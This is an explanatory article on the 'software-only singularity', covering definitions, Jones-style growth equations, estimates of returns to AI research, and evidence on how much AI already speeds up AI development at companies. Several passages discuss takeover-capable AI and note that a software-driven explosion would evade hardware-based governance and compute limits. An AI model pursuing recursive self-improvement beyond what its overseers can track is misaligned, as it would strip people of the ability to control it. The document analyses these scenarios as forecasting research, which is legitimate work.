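# Software-only singularity: fast digital progress, slow physical change, and what "singularity" means

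## What a software-only singularity is

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical runaway in AI progress that happens without any increase in the stock of computer chips. AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it further, so progress keeps speeding up. For example, a company's researchers might double the efficiency of their AI systems about twice a year. If AI systems then took over the research, within a year the doublings might be arriving every few weeks. Over that year, the company's data centre and the power lines and road outside it would look the same, and a half-built chip factory would be only a little further along.

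People use the term "software-only singularity" loosely, so two people can disagree about whether one is likely while having different events in mind. Most of the confusion is about which inputs to AI progress the definition allows to change.

### The inputs to AI progress

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, attributes AI progress to more computing power ("compute") and better software. Developers who use more compute usually use more data to match. Compute grows because companies spend more on chips and because hardware researchers get more computation out of each dollar. Scale alone can greatly improve a model. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was essentially a bigger GPT-2, yet it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's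 output was mostly incoherent.

"Software" here means everything except the hardware. It includes the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good training data, and the fine-tuning that turns a predictor of internet text into a useful assistant. It also includes "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use a web browser or work alongside copies of itself. Some software improvements give the same performance for less compute, and others let a system do something no earlier system could. Forethought admits that the distinction between the two is blurry, since a developer who can train the same model with half the compute can also train a bigger model with the original amount.

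Efficiency is the easier of the two to measure, by comparing how much compute a system needs to reach a fixed score with how much it needed a year earlier. Forethought put the most weight on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a model of given quality fell faster, partly for reasons unrelated to software, and Forethought chose a doubling time of roughly six months for both training and running efficiency.

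The last input is research labour. Today people do this research, with growing help from AI, and their work improves both hardware and software. The scenario leaves out the hardware improvements and replaces the researchers with AI systems, so the systems doing the research are also its product.

An improvement counts as software if it can reach the AI system without new equipment. Rewriting code so that existing chips waste less time meets this test. Chip design counts as hardware, even though engineers do it on computers, because a new design helps nobody until a factory has made the chip.

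Data is hard to classify as either compute or software. Forethought groups more data with more compute, but counts better ways of obtaining data as software. In the comments on a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, one reader complained that almost nobody separates better algorithms from better data. Another expected AI companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments by the time AI automates AI research, and gave this as a main reason for doubting a software-only singularity. The worry is serious because, if much of what looks like software progress comes from buying data from outside firms and human experts, AI labour on a fixed set of chips cannot simply repeat it at a hundred times the speed.

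### Where the term comes from

The earliest prominent use appears to be in Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra chips:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the equation refers to the largest training run at a given time. If software improves tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one operation in 2025 does as much as ten did in 2020. Because the three terms are multiplied, their growth rates add. In the software-only case, the second and third terms stop growing, and the question is whether the first can keep accelerating by itself.

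Davidson thought that once AI matched human professionals at all cognitive tasks, software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He called this a "software-only singularity", in quotation marks, but it is hard to say whether he coined the phrase. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas. He also cited an older essay as a predecessor, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which argued for accelerating growth without trying to quantify it.

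Davidson explained the choice of word in a passage that a commenter quoted under the forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He contrasted a "software singularity", in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, with a "software fizzle", in which each takes longer. The term "singularity" here is mathematical. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit within a year, and the quantity in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Davidson did not expect any real quantity to reach infinity. He put about 65% on a software-only singularity occurring, and his median guess was that it would run for two or three orders of magnitude before the returns to research became too poor to sustain it. Older uses of "singularity", for a limit on what people can foresee or for a transformation of human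 life, do not depend on this mathematics.

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, two AI safety researchers, give the strictest short definition. A software-only singularity is growth with increasing returns that comes "just via the mechanism of AIs increasing the labor input" to research on AI software, while the compute input stays fixed. They also call such growth hyper-exponential, which means that its doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant as in exponential growth.

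The definition excludes some kinds of very rapid progress. If AI labour made software research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, a six-month doubling time would fall to about eighteen days, and AI would change drastically within a year. But because the doubling time would then stay constant, this would be very fast exponential growth, not a singularity. The definition also excludes acceleration that depends on a growing supply of chips.

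Forethought calls the process a "software intelligence explosion". Its *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, describes it as AI rapidly making itself smarter through better algorithms, with no new chips or data centres. The two names are interchangeable in practice, though "intelligence explosion" also implies an end point. In Forethought's 2025 report, such an explosion ends in AI well beyond human ability, whereas growth can meet Greenblatt and Mallen's definition for a while and then peter out.

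### A growth condition, an outcome and a speed

Many people use the phrase to mean an outcome, rather than the condition on growth described so far. In this outcome, digital work has changed enormously and physical work has hardly begun to change. One participant in the discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, who worked at OpenAI, expected the AI industry to speed up far earlier than the chip industry or the wider economy, and concluded that "we'll probably get a 'software singularity.'" He thought this was enough to worry about, because the danger depends much more on how smart AI systems are and whether they share human aims than on how many robot bodies they control.

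Greenblatt and Mallen also often find it more useful to ask about the outcome. They ask whether a leading developer could build "takeover-capable" AI without first using AI to expand compute production more than tenfold above its existing trend. Takeover-capable AI is, roughly, AI that would have a better than one-in-four chance of helping some coalition seize control of most resources if nobody else had powerful AI. They care about chip production because it is slow, conspicuous, and dependent on other people's cooperation. If OpenAI were selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch firm that builds chip-making machines, the world would notice, building new factories would slow things down, and ASML and the Netherlands might get a say in what happened next.

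The growth condition can hold without the outcome occurring. Suppose AI research would accelerate itself on a fixed set of chips, but the company is also buying hardware as fast as it can, and its AI systems help the chip industry grow more than tenfold in the meantime. The condition holds, but many new factories are being built too. In a reply under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, a commenter accepts that this could happen but considers it unlikely, arguing that the software loop, if it works at all, would usually finish before the factories were built.

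AI could also pass the threshold that matters without a runaway in software progress. Automation might give software research a single lasting boost that is large enough, while chip production continues on its old trend. Greenblatt and Mallen list other ways this could happen, including a large algorithmic advance of the kind that seems to have produced OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 in 2024. They conclude that a software-only singularity is not necessary for the outcome they worry about, and not clearly sufficient either, because the feedback loop might run too slowly to keep a developer competitive.

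Others use the phrase, or Forethought's equivalent, to mean progress of a certain speed. In the Epoch AI comment thread, the post's author proposed testing for an improvement in training efficiency of more than five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, in under a year. That requires nearly seventeen doublings, one every 22 days. At one doubling every six months, the same improvement would take a little over eight years. A reader objected that the test sounded like a proxy for whether takeoff will be fast, when the original question was whether a shortage of compute would prevent it. The author granted that the explanation had been poor but kept the threshold, because it is hard to put a probability on an unspecified event.

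A numerical threshold makes forecasts testable, but it doesn't specify what causes the progress. A company could meet the threshold by buying far more chips for its experiments, while a feedback loop that satisfied the strict condition but started slowly could fall short of the threshold for years.

Probability estimates also differ in how large a software-only singularity has to be to count. One estimate, in the discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, is roughly 50%, but a footnote restricts it to a singularity that yields more than 500 times the effective compute expected on trend, or about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Davidson's 65% was for accelerating growth to occur at all. Because the two figures are for different outcomes, the gap of 15 points doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree.

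The growth condition is the only one of these meanings that describes a mechanism. Most of the technical argument is about whether that mechanism would work, which depends on whether better software speeds up the next improvement more than the growing difficulty of research delays it.

### Takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, though writers define its start and end differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons from the research behind his report, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends at 100%. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value, and by "readily" he means profitably and within a year of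 adjustment. A software-only singularity would happen mainly after Davidson's endpoint, as AI goes from matching human professionals to greatly surpassing them. He guessed that this later period would last less than a year unless people chose to slow it down.

A takeoff can be this quick without any sudden leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

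Davidson also separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He estimated that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided that the AI was aligned with human aims. His *Takeoff speeds report* points out that impact could take off either more slowly or faster than capabilities. Regulation, caution and scarce equipment could keep capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or the delays could shrink as AI improves, in which case a long period of little impact would end abruptly. For instance, a company might keep its best systems working on AI research for as long as that was worthwhile, and release them to everyone else only when the research slowed.

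### Software, chip technology and the whole production chain

AI could also feed back into its own development by routes other than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the three types by how much of the supply chain AI is improving.

A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. In an "AI-technology" intelligence explosion, AI systems also design better chips, which factories have to make before anyone benefits. A "full-stack" intelligence explosion adds chip production, with AI and robots expanding everything from the supply of raw materials to the factories themselves. Each wider feedback loop has more room to grow but starts more slowly. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" argues that the wider loops could still produce an explosion if the software loop failed or levelled off early.

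A software explosion could happen inside one company, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve many industries and countries. The Forethought podcast describes the software version as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. It would be harder to govern partly because most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. They would track where chips go, or require safety tests for any system whose training exceeds a set amount of compute. Forethought's 2025 report warns that if software were improving very quickly, a compute limit would soon be a poor guide to what systems under that limit could do.

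### Why the definition holds compute fixed

Analyses of a software-only singularity hold compute fixed to isolate the software loop and see whether it could sustain itself, much as an economist assumes that all other prices stay the same. Nobody in this debate expects AI companies to stop buying chips. Forethought says that hardware probably would not stay constant once AI could automate AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be more likely as a result.

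The assumption that hardware stays fixed is more accurate when software progress is fast. The discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post puts recent growth in hardware for AI at around four times a year, counting both higher spending and better chips. At that rate, a company adds about 12% to its compute in a month. Software improving at the pace of the Epoch thread's threshold would get about 2.6 times better in the same month, so ignoring the new chips would cause little error. Over three years, the same hardware trend multiplies compute by 64, which is too large an increase to ignore.

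AI companies could also buy more chips without any new factories. When they wrote, Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. Switching production lines from phone chips to AI chips could therefore multiply the supply several times over. They do not count such a switch as an expansion of chip production.

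The strict condition is hard to observe because it concerns what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, and the supply has grown in every year for which there are data. In discussing the "software fizzle", Davidson notes that software progress can accelerate even when the returns to research are too weak for a singularity, so long as the stock of chips is growing faster and faster. If a company reported shorter and shorter doubling times while it filled new data centres, the cause could be a software-only singularity or just the accelerating growth of its hardware.

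## How AI research could speed itself up without new chips

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that can do all the work of its human researchers. Some of the chips run copies of the system, and the copies look for ways to improve it. They think of a change, write the code, test it on a small model, and put whatever works into the next version.

A change can help the next round of research in two ways. If it reduces the compute needed to run the system, the same chips can run more copies. If it reduces the compute needed to train the system, the company can use its usual training compute to build a more capable version, and each copy becomes a better researcher. Either way, the company has more research labour without buying chips, and the next improvement should come sooner.

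But while each trip round the loop gives the company more researchers, it also makes the next improvement harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

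Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of this research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. That alone would make progress much faster. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest. Charles Jones published it in 1995 as a model of how technology grows, and several researchers have since adapted it to AI:

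rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, which one can think of as the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run. L is the amount of research labour. The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for wasted effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a research team of constant size would improve its software by the same percentage every year, but when β is above 0, that percentage shrinks each year.

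In most industries L is a number of people, and better technology does not directly produce more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could be different because the product can do the research. If A counts the AI researchers that the chips can run, then L is proportional to A, and we can put A in its place:

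rate of improvement = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = A^(λ−β)

So the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves and progress fades, as in Davidson's "software fizzle". If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises.

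A more intuitive definition of r, from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), is that doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 2, doubling the input makes software four times as efficient. The same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, which is more than the next doubling requires.

### How the doublings add up

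According to the equation, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 2^(β−1) months.

With r = 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and so on. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With r = 0.5, β is 2, and the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

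After three years, software has doubled about six times with r = 2, three times with r = 1, and twice with r = 0.5, which makes it 64, 8 and 4 times as good. The differences are large, but all three gains are still finite. When r = 2, growth accelerates, and almost all of it comes in the last few months.

If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates much more gradually. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the infinite series takes about nine years to finish.

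### Why the infinity belongs to the model

In the example with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes 16 days, the twentieth takes 12 hours, and the thirtieth takes 23 minutes. A grows without limit as time approaches about 41 months. This mathematical singularity gives the scenario its name, and it is a good reason to stop trusting the equation some time before that date.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), like Davidson, does not take the infinity literally. It compares the equation to an exponential model of population growth, which can be very accurate at first and then fail as the population runs into a limit. Similarly, a curve that heads for infinity might describe AI progress well over many orders of magnitude before it too fails. The impossibility of infinite growth is therefore a weak argument against rapid acceleration, because the important question is how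 far the acceleration gets before it ends.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than a mathematical singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase for much the same condition as Greenblatt and Mallen's, with all outside inputs held fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They also point out that acceleration can be temporary. If AI is good at improving only some of a model's algorithms, progress may speed up only until the others hold it back.

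In the growth equation above, any constant r above 1 meets both conditions, but other equations can meet one without the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which the rate of improvement is A × log(A). The doubling times shrink forever, roughly in the pattern 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, but their sum has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity.

The paper concedes that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, but it also makes a more general argument about "generation time", the time one trip round the loop takes. A singularity requires this time to approach zero. If each new generation of AI always took at least a month to build, the improvements could keep getting larger and growth could be faster than exponential, but there would be no singularity.

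### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come mainly from the record of human researchers. If research effort and software have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If a field's software doubled in efficiency every year while its number of researchers doubled every two years, r would be 2.

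Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method in Forethought's 2025 report. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and compared its growth with efficiency gains in several fields. Besides Epoch AI's estimate for language models, they looked at image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every 4 to 6 months for translation and every 4 months for the board game Go, though these two estimates were rougher and covered shorter periods.

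Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates lists their range for r as 1 to 4. It also gives Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, and an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Most of these are above 1, but several of the ranges extend below it.

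The historical figures also need a lot of adjustment before they apply to a software-only singularity. In the discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, Davidson started with an Epoch AI estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. He doubled it because more efficient training also makes systems more capable, citing small machine-learning experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. He raised it to about 4 to account for better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. He then reduced it to about 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and reduced it further because researchers would no longer have ever-larger systems for which to invent new algorithms.

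In a 2025 report with Thomas Houlden, Davidson used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central value is close to the 1.4 he started with only because large upward and downward adjustments roughly cancelled. These adjustments are mostly educated guesses, so readers who doubt the downward ones will be confident of acceleration, and readers who doubt the upward ones will expect progress to fade.

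### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt tried to separate researchers' contribution from that of chips. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Over the same period, hardware was growing fourfold a year, and the labour force, adjusted for quality, was growing about twofold. He lowered the labour figure to 1.6 to allow for duplicated work.

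He then guessed, partly from polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. From these numbers he calculated that doubling labour would multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by 2.3, which is above the threshold of 2 needed for acceleration in his set-up. More pessimistic assumptions about the importance of compute gave 1.56, which means that progress would slow. He also made the earlier estimate of roughly 50% for a large software-only singularity.

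The 2.3 is not an estimate of r, and the method behind it was wrong. Another commenter noticed that Greenblatt had divided one year's growth in software by one year's growth in inputs, which made the answer depend on using a year as the unit of time. The correct method is to divide the growth rates. With Greenblatt's own figures, this gives about 0.9, or 0.99 if software improves fourfold a year. Acceleration requires a value above 1. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

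He had also assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles the labour that AI can supply. After reading Davidson's comment, he thought it more likely that labour would rise with the square of efficiency, so that each doubling of efficiency would produce two doublings of labour. This change alone would raise the corrected figure from 0.9 to about 1.8, which is enough to turn fading progress into rapid acceleration.

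### Measuring the loop as it runs today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much a somewhat better AI model helps people and machines build the next one, rather than starting from fully automated research. Companies could in principle measure this effect now. The paper's lead author, Cunningham, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The strength of the feedback loop can be calculated by multiplying three elasticities, each the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They link research effort to better algorithms, better algorithms to more capable AI, and more capable AI back to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates.

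Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 for the effect of research on algorithms. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so each doubling of inputs went with one doubling of efficiency. Their inputs include compute for experiments as well as people.

One estimate of how algorithms affect capabilities uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many AI benchmarks. If better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in training compute, as the estimate assumes, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

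The remaining elasticity is the hardest to measure, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. If doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points have to double research effort. This works out at about 15% more research productivity per point.

A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in this period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required around a tenfold gain.

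On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. The paper describes even this estimate as probably generous, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. Its formula can also be used to estimate the effect from how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Given a published range for the value of better models relative to more copies, companies would need to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. The paper has almost no data on the actual share.

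The loop may also be stronger than the calculation suggests. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect recent models to help more per point than older ones did. The threshold could also be lower than 15%. They cite one estimate that software, counting every kind of improvement, gets ten times more efficient each year instead of three. With that figure and no other changes to their calculation, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough.

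Newer company data may change the result again. According to a later METR study quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that its spending on compute was growing even faster.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post for the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Naam expects AI to carry out research autonomously at some point, but doesn't expect this to cause a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough, partly because real research at AI companies has proved much harder to automate than benchmark scores suggest.

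Naam's follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, raises an objection that applies to the growth equation. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solved many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems diminished very quickly and sometimes seemed to level off. If that also holds for AI research, doubling the number of copies adds much less useful labour than the equation predicts when λ is close to 1. Naam admits there is less experimental evidence on this than he would like.

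### More researchers or better ones

The growth equation treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that the equation models an explosion of labour but not the explosion of intelligence.

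Tadepalli's solution is to divide research into tasks and separate two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing far more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

Neither kind of progress is enough on its own. If only efficiency improves, the company gets much more work done on the automated tasks but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power provides the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

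The efficiency return is 1.07. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which imply that the compute needed for AI of a given quality falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew nearly as fast, by a factor of around 2.4 a year.

Tadepalli derives the capability return of 3.45 from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes in half its attempts. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

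Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of them, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% measures only how often the condition holds when the inputs vary across the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. One of Tadepalli's four sources implies that the compute requirement falls more than threefold each year. Another, which covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies a gain of about 9% a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the condition holds, more than knowing everything else combined.

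Even if both returns are above 1, an efficiency return of 1.07 is barely enough for progress to accelerate. With r = 1.07 in the earlier example, where the first doubling took 12 months, the tenth would still take 8 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Situation it describes | Result | Acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | AI does all the research | r of 1 to 4 | r above 1 |
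| Greenblatt, after the correction | AI does all the research | 0.9 to 0.99, or about twice that if labour rises with the square of efficiency | more than 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People and AI share the research | 9% more productivity per capability point | about 15% |
| Naam | The loop on current data | 5 to 10 times too weak | a loop that sustains itself |
| Tadepalli | AI takes over a growing share of tasks | returns of 1.07 and 3.45 | both above 1 |

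The estimates disagree partly because they describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of it, and a better model speeds up only the part that AI can help with. The loop could be too weak to sustain acceleration today but strong enough after full automation, so a high estimate of r is not evidence that acceleration has begun or is about to begin.

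The researchers also mean different things by better software. Greenblatt, like Cunningham and colleagues, measures how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Tadepalli mainly measures how much it takes to run one, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can have. Eth and Davidson consider both. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model but not to run it, the company does not automatically get twice as many researchers. It may get better ones, but then someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and Davidson's guess about this doubled his estimate of r.

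"Capability" is also used in different senses. Suppose a new model writes better code than the old one at the same cost. Eth and Davidson would call this a gain in capability. Tadepalli would call it a gain in efficiency, since AI could already write code. Cunningham and colleagues would count it as a gain in capability to the extent that it raises the model's benchmark score, which may track skill at research better or worse than skill at other work. Tadepalli says that capability is improving quickly enough but efficiency may not be, while Eth and Davidson remark that new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency. These claims are compatible because they rest on different ways of dividing up the same progress.

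The most important difference between the estimates may be how research effort is measured. Eth and Davidson count people, as does Tadepalli. But the researchers who made the past decade's discoveries also had rapidly growing compute for their experiments, and their automated successors would not have that growth in a software-only singularity. If the added compute drove much of the progress, dividing software progress by growth in headcount overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues include compute and estimate that total inputs tripled each year, while Tadepalli puts staff growth at 2.4-fold. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by Cunningham and colleagues' input growth lowers the efficiency return from 1.07, which implies accelerating progress, to 0.84, which implies fading progress.

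## How much AI already speeds up AI research and training

AI companies can measure part of the feedback loop before AI can do all the research, because their staff already give it much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) describes how quickly this happened. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like staff at other technology companies. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit entire files. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

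Agents now help with most steps in building a model. They write the code for experiments, run them, watch for crashes and plot the results. They filter training data and write practice problems for new models, along with the programs that mark the answers. They also optimise kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

When experiments are easier to run, researchers can also change which ideas they try. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that one Anthropic researcher said some very promising discoveries came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

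### Faster training code

Anthropic gives its new models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. Its best model made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original program wastes nearly all of its running time. Commercial training code has much less waste, because engineers have spent years removing it. The test is good evidence that AI has become much better at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that training a commercial model has become 52 times cheaper.

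AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made smaller gains on systems Google was using. It prompts Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version with automatic tests, and uses the best versions as starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, cutting training time by 1%. It also sped up a kernel for attention, a standard component of language models, by up to 32.5%, and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

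The 23% kernel speedup cut training time by only 1% because the kernel took up about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. With the data-centre rule, AI did get more out of a fixed stock of chips, but a company whose hardware grows fourfold a year adds the same 0.7% in about two days.

### Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

The same arithmetic applies to people. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, they get 1.8 times as much done. Even if the code took no time, their output would only double.

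Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase a company's code output only so much, because each project still has to wait for the other steps. So when a company's staff produce many times more code, either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code has little value. One commenter under Kwa's post described a team that could test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before.

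Staff surveys are also a poor guide to overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR considered them very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

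Even the twelvefold figure may not be enough for a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that such a loop requires productivity to rise by about 15% for each point on the capabilities index, which compounds to about twelvefold over 18 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points above the model they started from, and the newest internal models are probably more than 2 points above Opus 4.8, so the required gain is probably more than twelvefold.

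### How much AI does on its own

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. If that 26% took no time and the other 74% went at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

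OpenAI's *Research Acceleration*, from September 2026, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

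In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data, including a November update, to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about 9 minutes. On METR's benchmark, the comparable figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours in early 2026. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

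Part of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. But Naam calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks exceed the company data by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which is more than this difference in speed can explain. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which much real research lacks.

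AI could speed up research a great deal even if it is reliable only on short tasks. A researcher who checks on several agents every 15 minutes may get far more done than one who works alone. But these agents are still far from the automated researchers in the growth equation that can multiply without human supervision.

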